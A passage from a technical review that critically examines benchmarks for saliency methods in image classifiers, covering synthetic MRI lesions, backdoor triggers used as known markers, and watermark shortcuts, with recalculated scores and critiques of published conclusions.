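Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on these lesions, in slices reduced to 128×128 pixels. PatternLocal and LIME scored small regions, computed from each slice, rather than single pixels. The researchers first used all attributions, and then only those above 0.9 on a scale where the highest is 1. Lower values are better in every column.

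| Method | EMD, all | IME, all | EMD, above 0.9 | IME, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |

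This table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. When all attributions are counted, PatternLocal beats only LIME and does worse than both edge filters. When only those above 0.9 are counted, PatternLocal has the lowest EMD, but integrated gradients puts 46% of its remaining attribution on lesions, compared with 17% for PatternLocal.

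Gjølbye and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that people look mainly at the strongest regions. That is reasonable, but the threshold keeps much more of the map for some methods than for others. PatternLocal keeps 2.5 regions per slice on average, whereas a method that scores single pixels may keep only a few pixels. A few pixels can't cover three to five lesions, so the EMD stays high even if every pixel lies on a lesion.

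The filters' IME of 1.000 means that their strongest responses almost never fell on a lesion. The lesions are diffuse, and a brain scan has stronger edges of its own. A uniform map would be a useful addition to the table. If lesions covered 3% of a slice, such a map would have an IME of 0.97, the same as PatternLocal's with all attributions.

### Do methods fail because scans aren't photographs?

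*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) compares common saliency methods on structural brain scans and reports systematic failures in the two most popular ones. Grad-CAM failed to locate the relevant structure, for example when the target was the thickness of the insula (a fold of the cortex) or the volume of the caudate (a small structure deep in the brain). LRP highlighted irrelevant areas. SmoothGrad scored consistently well. The paper attributes the failures to a domain mismatch, since the methods were developed on natural photographs and don't transfer reliably to images with different statistics.

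A simpler explanation for the Grad-CAM result is that the method's grid is so coarse that a small structure may fit into one or two cells in any kind of image. Inserting equally small markers into photographs would show whether brain scans pose a special problem. The LRP result is also hard to reconcile with Budding and colleagues' finding that LRP-z worked better on MRI than on Perlin noise, although different LRP rules and tasks could explain the discrepancy. Either way, the results don't show that LRP fails on brain scans in general or that SmoothGrad will work for every network and lesion.

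### How far the controls go

XAI-TRIS controls signal strength with $\alpha$, which prevents one method from looking better because it was tested on brighter shapes. But a fixed $\alpha$ doesn't fix the contrast. Because the designers scale the shapes by their sum of squares, a shape that covers a fraction $p$ of the image has a brightness, in standard deviations of the noise, of about

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{p}}$$

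With $\alpha = 0.2$, a shape that covers 4% of the image has a brightness of 1.25. An XOR image has two such shapes, which together cover 8%, and each has a brightness of 0.88. Scores for different tasks at the same $\alpha$ therefore aren't directly comparable.

In the MRI benchmark, the contrast between lesion and tissue varies even within one image. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, the centre of each lesion has a brightness of 0.5 whatever the tissue behind it. Such a lesion is obvious on tissue with a brightness of 0.2 and invisible on tissue with a brightness of 0.5. Oliveira and colleagues say the lesions are multiplied into the scan, which would make the contrast depend on the tissue's brightness in a different way. Neither procedure makes all lesions equally visible, and a saliency map that doesn't highlight a faint lesion may be correct because the network didn't detect it either.

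Testing on several backgrounds shows whether a ranking of saliency methods holds on more than one. But each background needs its own network, so a change in score can come from the method, the network or the scoring. Oliveira and colleagues matched the networks' accuracy, which removes one difference between them. Two equally accurate networks can still rely on different pixels, particularly if only one background contains suppressors.

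Blurring the outlines of inserted shapes weakens the advantage of edge filters. An unblurred edge of height 1 gives a Laplace response of 1, and the blur in XAI-TRIS reduces this to about 0.1. The filters still found the shapes on correlated noise, but on brain scans they missed lesions that were less blurred. Experimenters therefore can't tell from the amount of blur alone whether an edge filter will work, and need to run the filter on the finished images.

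None of these experiments tests what happens when a marker's brightness matches its surroundings. Budding and colleagues came closest by multiplying a lesion into the scan, which keeps some of the tissue's pattern. Exact matching would remove most of the colour confound, since methods that multiply by pixel values would scale the marker and its neighbours by the same factor. Matching wouldn't help if the marker, its surroundings and the reference image were all black.

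A marker that matches the background's average brightness can still differ from it in texture. Suppose a marker consists of stripes one pixel wide, with values of 0.4 and 0.6, on a plain background of 0.5. Using the raw image as a saliency map gives the marker a relative importance of 1, the same as a random map. A Laplace filter gives 0.4 inside the marker and at most 0.1 just outside it, so the marker stands out clearly in the filter's output. A marker has to differ from its surroundings in some way for the network to use it, and a simple filter can often detect the same difference.

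## Backdoor triggers compared with an edge detector

A backdoored model has learned from altered training images to give a chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. It behaves normally on other images. In a saliency benchmark, the trigger serves as a marker with a known effect. If a network recognises a harvester in a photograph but outputs "tench" (a fish) when a yellow square is added to the corner, the square must have affected the output. This doesn't show which pixels of the square the network used, and an edge detector might find the square without using the network.

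### Overlap and recovery

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven methods on 36 backdoored VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks. The methods were the gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, which hides one group of pixels at a time. Half of the networks had a single trigger, a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The others had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, texture or shape and led to different answers. The triggers sat in the bottom-right corner or at random positions.

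To score a map, the researchers ran the Canny edge detector on it and drew one box around all the edges it found. They then calculated three scores:

- Overlap is the IoU of this box and a box around the trigger.
- The recovery rate is the share of images that the network classifies correctly after the original pixels replace everything inside the detected box.
- The recovery difference is the share of pixels that still differ from the original image after this replacement.

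The two scores in the next table are for ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner.

| Method | Overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Grad-CAM came last by overlap and first by recovery because recovery has no penalty for a box that is too large. A box around the whole image would restore the original photograph exactly, so its recovery rate would equal the network's accuracy on ordinary images and its recovery difference would be zero.

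This weakens the paper's main conclusion, that only LIME uncovers the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovery rate in 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers. But for triggers of different shapes in the corner, its recovery rate was 1.00 and its overlap was 0.17 or 0.18 in all three architectures, so its boxes were probably five or six times as large as the triggers.

Overlap has the opposite problem, because a single stray highlight can greatly lower the score. Suppose a map highlights exactly a 20-by-20-pixel corner trigger, plus a bright spot 100 pixels further up and to the left. The box around both then measures about 120 by 120 pixels, and the overlap is 400 / 14,400, or about 0.03.

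Lin and colleagues also found that the recovery difference grew with the trigger's size, and concluded that the methods have trouble with large triggers. But if a method misses half of the trigger at every size, it leaves 200 altered pixels for a 20-pixel square and 1,800 for a 60-pixel one. The score gets nine times worse even though the method finds the same proportion of the trigger.

### A coarse map of a small trigger

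Grad-CAM's low overlap is largely due to the coarse resolution of its maps. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels. A 20×20-pixel trigger in the corner lies within one cell. The highest overlap Grad-CAM can reach by highlighting whole cells is therefore 400 / 1,024 = 0.39, when it highlights only that cell.

Programs usually enlarge the grid smoothly, which spreads the highlight further. With linear interpolation, the values fall from the centre of the highlighted cell, 16 pixels from the image's border, to zero at the centre of the next cell, 48 pixels from the border, so the highlight fills 48×48 = 2,304 pixels. The next table compares this single highlight's overlap with what Lin and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

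| Corner trigger | Overlap of a 48×48 highlight | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 400 / 2,304 = 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 40×40 | 1,600 / 2,304 = 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 60×60 | 2,304 / 3,600 = 0.64 | 0.74 |

An identical map therefore scores about four times as high on a 40-pixel trigger as on a 20-pixel one. The calculation is simplified, since a larger trigger can activate more cells, but it shows that the measured rise from 0.16 to 0.59 doesn't necessarily mean that Grad-CAM explained the second network better.

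The overlap also depends on the trigger's position. Only about one in five possible positions keeps a 20-pixel trigger inside a single cell. If the trigger touches four cells and Grad-CAM highlights all four, the overlap is at most 400 / 4,096 = 0.10.

The grid doesn't explain all of Grad-CAM's failures. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a finer grid of 14×14 cells, but Grad-CAM's overlap was still between 0.17 and 0.26 for corner triggers of every size. Lin and colleagues report that the maps highlighted only a small area inside the trigger. Replacing that area usually didn't restore the right answer, so the network could still recognise the trigger from what was left.

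One remedy is to score each map on its own grid. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that recognise AI-generated photographs. It counts a cell as part of the marked region if the mask covers at least half of it. A 20-pixel trigger covers at most 39% of a ResNet-50 cell, so it would disappear from the mask under this rule. A benchmark with such small triggers could instead report the best overlap that each method's grid allows.

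### Position, colour and shape

Moving a trigger can reverse the ranking of the methods. The following overlaps are for VGG-16 and a 60-pixel square.

| Method | Corner | Random position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Feature ablation | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.42 |

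Occlusion falls from first to last in the ranking when the trigger appears at random positions instead of in a fixed corner. Lin and colleagues explain that occlusion moves its patch in fixed steps and feature ablation uses fixed groups of pixels, so a randomly placed trigger rarely lines up with either. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient's overlap nearly doubled and the gradient has no grid. The networks also differ, because one could learn to detect the trigger in the corner, whereas the other had to recognise it anywhere.

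The effects of colour, texture and shape also varied between networks. For triggers in the corner, the gradient's overlap was 0.67 for colours and 0.54 for textures on VGG-16, but 0.18 and 0.48 on ResNet-50. Each figure is an average over eight triggers, so it can't show whether dark triggers scored lower than bright ones.

Some of these averages probably rest on very few images, because Lin and colleagues scored only images in which the trigger changed the network's answer. For shapes at random positions, every recovery rate on VGG-16 is a multiple of 1/4 and every one on ResNet-50 is a multiple of 1/7. This suggests that, out of 100 test photographs, they scored about four for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-50.

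### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

Lin and colleagues compared the methods only with one another. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) added an edge detector to the comparison. Its benchmark contains 12 triggers of three types: patches such as a smiley or a clownfish, visual styles such as jaguar fur, and objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as forks. Casper, Li and colleagues used only the patches to test saliency methods. The patches measured 64×64 pixels, or 8.2% of the image, and could appear anywhere in it.

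Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods on 100 photographs with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. In the paper, the score is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the map and the trigger's mask, but on the project's website they describe it as the average distance between the attributions and the mask.

Suppose a map gives every patch pixel 0.5 and every other pixel 0.1. Anyone looking at it would see the patch, and its correlation with the mask is 1. But its average distance from the mask is 0.082 × 0.5 + 0.918 × 0.1 = 0.13, which is worse than a blank map's 0.082. Correlation is the better choice here because it ignores the map's overall brightness and contrast.

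Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average: the gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation (which swaps pixel values between images) and Shapley value sampling (which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features). The remaining ten, including integrated gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation, did not.

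Occlusion's success is surprising because in the previous experiment it had the lowest overlap of all seven methods for 60-pixel triggers at random positions, on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The size of the occluding patch may explain the difference. If the patch hides only part of a large trigger, the rest can still produce the same answer, so the map may not highlight the trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, large features and sets of features.

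### Weak methods or easy triggers

The edge detector might do well because the patches have strong edges. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of the patches so that the networks wouldn't just learn to detect sharp edges. Blurring weakens the square outline, but edges inside the patch remain, such as the features of a smiley or the stripes of a clownfish.

Even so, a reasonably good saliency map should beat an edge detector on this score. Suppose the detector marks 30% of the pixels inside the patch and 10% of those outside, so that edges are three times as dense in the patch. If $p$ is the patch's share of the image, $a$ and $b$ are the marked fractions inside and outside, and $q = pa + (1-p)b$, the correlation is

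$$\frac{(a-b)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = 0.17$$

A map that marks only a quarter of the patch, and nothing outside it, would score 0.48. Strong edges alone are therefore a poor explanation for a method scoring below the edge detector.

A better excuse is that the score depends on the signs of the map's values. If a map gives half of the patch's pixels +1, the other half −1 and the rest of the image 0, its correlation with the mask is zero. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to 1. An edge detector's output has no negative values, so it can't cancel out in this way.

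The results fit this explanation. Of the ten methods that use gradients, only the plain gradient beat the edge detector on average. Captum, the software library that Casper and colleagues used, returns absolute values for the plain gradient by default but keeps the signs for the other nine. Scoring the absolute values of all the maps would show how much of the failure is due to cancellation.

The test may also have penalised some correct maps. Two of the four patches change the network's answer only in photographs of a particular object (wallets for the green star, red wolves for the strawberry). The network has to recognise both the wallet and the star, so a correct map should highlight both, but the mask contains only the star. Casper and colleagues don't say whether they used these two patches in the saliency test.

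There is separate evidence that edge maps can do well on location scores without reflecting what a network uses. Kuturin and colleagues compared saliency methods with three maps that ignore the network: random noise, a bright spot in the centre, and the image's edges. They used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region, and they knew which region it had been asked to alter.

| Map | Brightest point in the edited region | Advantage over a random map after blurring (95% interval) |
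|---|---|---|
| Edge map | 65.0% | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |
| Centre spot | 56.0% | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) |
| Occlusion | 60.5% | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Integrated gradients | 17.0% | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) |

The edge map's brightest point fell in the edited region more often than that of any saliency method that gave a usable map for all 200 photographs. The last column shows the average drop in the network's score as the highlighted regions were blurred step by step. On this measure, the edge map had no clear advantage over random noise. Integrated gradients did have a clear advantage, although its brightest point was rarely in the edited region.

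The edited regions are less reliable markers than backdoor triggers. The network learned from wholly generated photographs, and it classified only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake. For many of the other 125, a saliency map that avoids the edited region could be correct.

The blurring test has its own bias because occlusion, in this study, also hides regions by blurring them and so measures nearly the same thing. With an earlier version of the network, replacing blur with the average colour turned the advantage of several region-based methods into a disadvantage. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat this check with the network in the table.

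### Four criteria for a benchmark

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, propose four requirements for a trustworthy test:

- The test must not change the model. Retraining it on images with deleted pixels breaks this rule.
- The test images must resemble the training images. Painting pixels black breaks this one.
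- The correct attribution must be known.
- The score must respond to changes in the attribution.

Their benchmark, BackX, uses backdoored networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet. It replaces an image's highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the same image without the trigger, then measures how often the network still predicts the trigger's target class. It also reports trigger recall, the fraction of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-scoring. This is the same calculation as Sun and colleagues' confounder sensitivity, except that the number of selected pixels can vary.

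Yang and colleagues give BackX 3.5 points out of 4 and the other benchmarks between 2 and 3. They fault the test by Lin and colleagues for not guaranteeing that the trigger alone changes the answer. BackX loses half a point because an image with half a trigger may be unlike anything in training, so the benchmark can't completely rule out unfamiliar images.

None of the four criteria requires a comparison with a map that ignores the network. An edge detector that found the trigger would do well on both BackX scores, but none of the nine methods BackX tests is an edge detector. BackX also leaves out occlusion and LIME as unreliable and slow, although occlusion did best in the comparison by Casper and colleagues.

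One BackX result suggests that the nine methods it tests aren't simply following contrast. Yang and colleagues varied the visibility of the triggers and found that clearer ones didn't lead to higher trigger recall. An edge detector's recall should rise as the trigger becomes clearer.

### Absolute values

BackX also measures how much a method's score depends on how researchers process its map before scoring. Plain-gradient methods, including SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM, did better with absolute values on all three datasets. Integrated gradients and related methods also benefited, but less on datasets with darker images. Grad-CAM was largely unaffected.

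Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the trigger covers 100 of them. Half of the trigger's pixels have a gradient of +3 and the other half −3, while gradients in the rest of the image lie between −1 and +1. If the benchmark selects the 100 pixels with the highest absolute values, trigger recall is 100%. If it uses signed values instead, it selects the 50 positive trigger pixels and 50 background pixels, so recall is 50%. A second method with 70% recall in both cases would rank below the gradient method when the benchmark uses absolute values, but above it when the benchmark uses signed values.

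Using absolute values for every method would also be unfair. The sign of a plain gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. A black part of a trigger can have a negative gradient because its blackness supports the class, so discarding the sign makes sense. With integrated gradients, however, a negative score means that the pixel's change from the reference lowered the class score, so taking the absolute value would count evidence against the class as evidence for it.

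BackX therefore uses absolute values for the gradient methods and original values for the others. This choice is reasonable, but it is based partly on results from the same benchmark, so the rankings show each method under favourable conditions. Someone who uses a software library's default settings may get a different ranking.

### Which output the map explains

A network first calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A saliency map can explain either. For two classes, let $z_t$ be the logit of the trigger's class, $z_o$ that of the original class, and $P$ the probability of the trigger's class. The gradient of the probability is

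$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = P(1-P)\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_o}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The logit map omits the second term in the brackets. Suppose a photograph of a dog contains a trigger. A trigger pixel affects only $z_t$, and a pixel on the dog's face affects only $z_o$, each with a gradient of 2. If there are equal numbers of each kind of pixel, the maps are as follows.

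| | Trigger pixel | Face pixel | Mask share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Probability | $2P(1-P)$ | $-2P(1-P)$ | 50% |

Both maps are correct. The first shows what raised the score of the trigger's class, and the second also shows what supported the competing class. A benchmark that counts only the trigger as correct penalises the second map for highlighting the dog's face.

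In BackX, Grad-CAM and the related method FullGrad did better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and its relatives did better with logits. Results for the plain-gradient methods varied. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew, so they matter most for tasks with few classes, including the two-class tasks common in marker experiments. According to the main text, the final comparison uses logits for integrated gradients and its relatives, but according to the appendix, it uses probabilities.

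With these settings, the gradient methods generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, as did integrated gradients and its relatives. Integrated gradients and its relatives did best on traffic signs, and the gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of its deficit, as it did with the 20-pixel squares.

Whether to take absolute values also depends on the choice of output. In the dog example, the probability map's original values rank every trigger pixel above every face pixel, so trigger recall is 100%. With absolute values, the two kinds of pixel tie, and choosing between them at random lowers recall to about 50%. In the earlier example, by contrast, taking absolute values doubled the recall.

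## Watermarks on cat and dog photographs

A photographer's watermark is the best-known shortcut that a saliency map has helped to find. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. The classifier's LRP maps for some horse photographs were brightest in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark at the bottom, which nobody had noticed when the collection became a benchmark. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that LRP had revealed that the classifier relied on the watermark.

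They were right about the classifier, but their edits to the images are better evidence for this than the map. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after they removed the watermark, and it labelled a picture of a sports car on a meadow "horse" after they added the watermark.

As a control, Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep neural network with similar accuracy on horses. Removing the watermark changed neither its prediction nor its LRP map, which suggests that LRP can assign little relevance to a watermark that a network doesn't use. However, they showed this on one example photograph and didn't measure it across many.

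The classifier that relied on the watermark was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. It summarised the edges in small areas of a greyscale image and applied a linear model to the summaries. LRP spread each summary's score evenly over the pixels of its area, so a bright pixel got no more than the dark one next to it. The horse case is therefore weak evidence about LRP maps of neural networks, where pixel values affect the scores.

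Clark and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that saliency maps show what a neural network has learned. They inserted a watermark into photographs of cats and dogs and varied whether it could help a network tell the two animals apart.

### Three training sets

They used 4,800 photographs of each animal, reduced to 128×128 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The watermark was a Q-shaped logo with some text. If $x$ is the original value of a pixel and $w$ is the watermark's value there, the new value is

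$$x' = 1 - w(1 - x)$$

In the logo and text, $w$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 rises to between 0.8 and 0.9. A white pixel stays white. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so its relative importance can't exceed 8.3.

There were three versions of the training data:

- In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it.
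- In the last version, no photograph had it.

Clark and colleagues made five random splits of the photographs and trained five networks on each split of each version. They drew maps for 1,440 test photographs per split, once with the watermark on every photograph and once without it. The two sets of photographs are otherwise identical, so other differences in content can't explain a change in a network's scores between them.

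They tested deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. The last of these shares out positive and negative contributions separately. If $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, the values that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their deep network. The model-free comparators were a Laplace filter and the raw image.

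### What could make a watermark light up

Clark and colleagues compared four explanations for a high score on the watermark. The watermark might help to predict the class (informativeness), the network might use it to remove noise (suppression), the network might never have seen it before (novelty), or its brightness or contrast might make it stand out from the picture (salience). Each explanation predicts a different pattern across the three kinds of network.

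| Explanation | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | High | Low | Low |
| Suppression | High | High | Low |
| Novelty | Low | Low | High |
| Salience | High | High | High |

Under salience, the Laplace filter and the raw image should also score high.

If saliency maps highlight informative regions and the watermark always appears in the same place, the maps of class-linked networks should also highlight that place in images without the watermark. If the watermark can appear anywhere, information about its absence is spread over the whole image. Clark and colleagues therefore tested both a fixed position at the top centre and random positions.

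### The networks did use the watermark

The next table gives the AUROC for ranking dogs above cats, with watermarks at random positions.

| Training | Class-linked test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.918 | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| Balanced | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| No watermark | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.897 |

The class-linked networks' score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. They still scored 0.87 on photographs without watermarks, so they could tell cats from dogs without the mark. A network that detected only the watermark would have scored 0.80 on the class-linked test and 0.50 on the balanced one, so these networks used both the animal and the watermark.

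These figures also allow an estimate of how much the watermark mattered. Let $a$ be the probability of ranking the dog higher when only the dog has the watermark, and $b$ the same probability when only the cat has it. Suppose that pairs in which both or neither have it score 0.869. Such pairs make up 32% of the class-linked test and 50% of the balanced one, so

$$0.32 \times 0.869 + 0.64a + 0.04b = 0.918$$

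$$0.5 \times 0.869 + 0.25a + 0.25b = 0.793$$

The solution is $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.46$. Moving the watermark from the dog to the cat therefore changed the ranking from nearly certain to slightly worse than chance. The watermark had a large effect on the output of these networks, regardless of what the maps show.

### High scores after every kind of training

The maps barely reflected the difference in training. The next table gives the mean relative importance of the watermarked area in cat photographs with the watermark in its fixed position. The results for dog photographs followed the same pattern.

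| Map | Class-linked: with / without watermark | Balanced: with / without | Never in training: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
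| Laplace filter | 1.79 / 1.07 | the same | the same |
| Raw image | 1.40 / 0.97 | the same | the same |

For most methods, relative importance was near 2 with the watermark and near 1 without it, regardless of how the network was trained. A person who saw these maps would suspect a balanced network of relying on the watermark almost as much as a class-linked one. The Laplace filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79, higher than any method's score for the watermark in a balanced network.

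Clark and colleagues measured how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explains ($R^2$). Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation. It also explained 39% for the Laplace filter and 51% for the raw image. The difference between class-linked and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. The class-linked networks still scored higher with every method, and the difference was highly statistically significant because there were so many photographs.

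The figure of 2% to 3% makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. The calculation includes the photographs without a watermark, where there is nothing to highlight, and the large gap between photographs with and without the watermark inflates the total variation. For two equally large groups whose means differ by $d$ and whose standard deviation is $s$,

$$R^2 = \frac{d^2/4}{d^2/4 + s^2}$$

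On watermarked photographs alone, the published means and standard errors give $d = 0.33$ and $s = 0.34$ for LRP-αβ, so $R^2$ is about 19%, compared with about 15% for LRP-ε and about 10% for the other three methods. These are estimates from rounded figures, but the same calculation on all photographs gives results close to the published values.

An $R^2$ of 19% is still too low for a dependable test. Suppose someone saw two watermarked photographs with their LRP-αβ scores, one score from each kind of training, and guessed that the higher score came from class-linked training. If the scores are normally distributed, the guess would be right about 75% of the time, or about 69% with integrated gradients. These scores are averages over five networks, so a user with one network of each kind would probably do worse.

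The table is also evidence against explaining the scores by salience alone. The photographs are the same in every column, so their brightness and edges can't explain why LRP-αβ gave the watermark 3.18 in networks trained without it and 1.77 in balanced ones. Novelty would explain this difference, but not the high scores in the other networks. Clark and colleagues first write that their results rule out informativeness, suppression and novelty as drivers, and later that informativeness and novelty can't be completely dismissed. The later statement fits the numbers better.

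The results for unmarked photographs give little support to the explanation based on informativeness. With the fixed position, integrated gradients gave the area where the watermark would have been a value of 1.11 in class-linked networks and 1.03 in balanced ones. The networks may have treated the watermark's absence as the default, as Zhou and colleagues suggested for their bird photographs.

Clark and colleagues also looked for the pattern that accounts for the most variation across all maps of watermarked photographs. They put the maps into one matrix, subtracted the average map, and computed the first singular vector. The watermark was visible in this vector for every method and kind of training, as well as for the Laplace filter and the raw images. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because a watermark can be visible without being bright. In the raw images, the formula for $x'$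 shrinks the differences between photographs inside the watermark to between 20% and 40% of their original size. The watermark should therefore appear as an area of unusually low variation.

These results also affect automated searches for shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy to avoid inspecting thousands of maps by hand. It sorts LRP maps into groups with similar patterns. For horses, it found four groups. Maps in two of them highlighted the watermark, one group for upright photographs and the other for wide ones. If maps highlight a watermark regardless of how the network was trained, SpRAy could produce such a group even for a network that doesn't rely on the watermark.

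SpRAy can still help researchers choose what to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of repeated border pixels added to make the photographs square, a cue that manual inspection had missed. When they changed how they filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly.

### The same pictures with inverted values

A bright watermark has high pixel values and sharp edges, and either could attract attribution. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same, and the networks learned to use the watermark just as before. The AUROC of the class-linked networks fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on balanced data.

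If $y = 1 - x$ is the inverted value of a pixel, the watermark now changes it to

$$y' = wy$$

The watermark therefore reduces the stored values to between 20% and 40% of their original values. The raw image's relative importance falls with the watermark, but the Laplace filter's doesn't change, because the filter uses only absolute differences between neighbouring pixels.

With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark raised relative importance after every kind of training, as it did for the Laplace filter. With GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, it lowered relative importance after every kind of training, as it did for the raw image. With integrated gradients, it lowered relative importance in class-linked and balanced networks but made no visible difference in networks that had never seen a watermark.

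Most of this follows from the formulas. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP (both with an all-zero reference) and LRP-ε multiply by pixel values, so they give low scores to pixels with low stored values. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by pixel values. LRP-αβ does use them, but divides each contribution by the total for a small patch. If the watermark dims a whole patch by the same factor, each pixel's share stays the same, which may be why LRP-αβ didn't reverse. In the networks trained without the watermark, a strong response to the unfamiliar shape may have offset the low pixel values under integrated gradients.

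"Salience" is a misleading name for what affected GradientSHAP and LRP-ε. A watermark is equally conspicuous to a person under either encoding, yet these methods raised its score under one and lowered it under the other, because their scores depended on the stored numbers. Clark and colleagues include high pixel values in their definition of salience, but this combines two different faults, dependence on stored values and edge tracing. A better reference image could fix the first but not the second.

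### Darker animals and lighter vehicles

Clark and colleagues also tested a change to the whole image. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from MS-COCO and described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. They adjusted the lightness values of each photograph to follow one of three distributions, with a mean of 0.33 (dark), 0.5 (normal) or 0.67 (light).

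In the class-linked data, half of the animals were dark, half of the vehicles were light, and the rest were normal. In the balanced data, a quarter of each class was dark and a quarter was light. A third set contained only normal photographs. Networks trained on the class-linked data fell from an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, a much larger drop than the watermark caused. The other networks stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 on every test.

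There is no marker mask here, so the score compares the lightness channel with the average channel. If $a_i^H$, $a_i^L$ and $a_i^S$ are the attributions to a pixel's hue, lightness and saturation, the relative importance of lightness is

$$\frac{\sum_i |a_i^L|}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_i \left(|a_i^H| + |a_i^L| + |a_i^S|\right)}$$

It is 1 if the three channels get equal attribution and 3 if lightness gets everything.

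For a class-linked network, darkness is evidence of an animal and lightness is evidence of a vehicle, so both should raise the importance of the lightness channel. With four of the five methods, light photographs scored higher than normal ones and dark photographs scored lower, regardless of how the network was trained. The raw image showed the same pattern. If hue and saturation both average 0.3, the raw image scores 1.07 for a dark photograph, 1.36 for a normal one and 1.58 for a light one.

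Unlike the other methods, deconvolution gave the lightness channel slightly more attribution for both dark and light photographs than for normal ones in class-linked networks, and showed no noticeable difference in the other networks. This pattern is expected if attribution tracks informativeness, and Clark and colleagues call it the desired behaviour. The success is surprising because deconvolution often just redraws the image. Their statement that low-level image properties dominate all tested attributions is too strong for this case.

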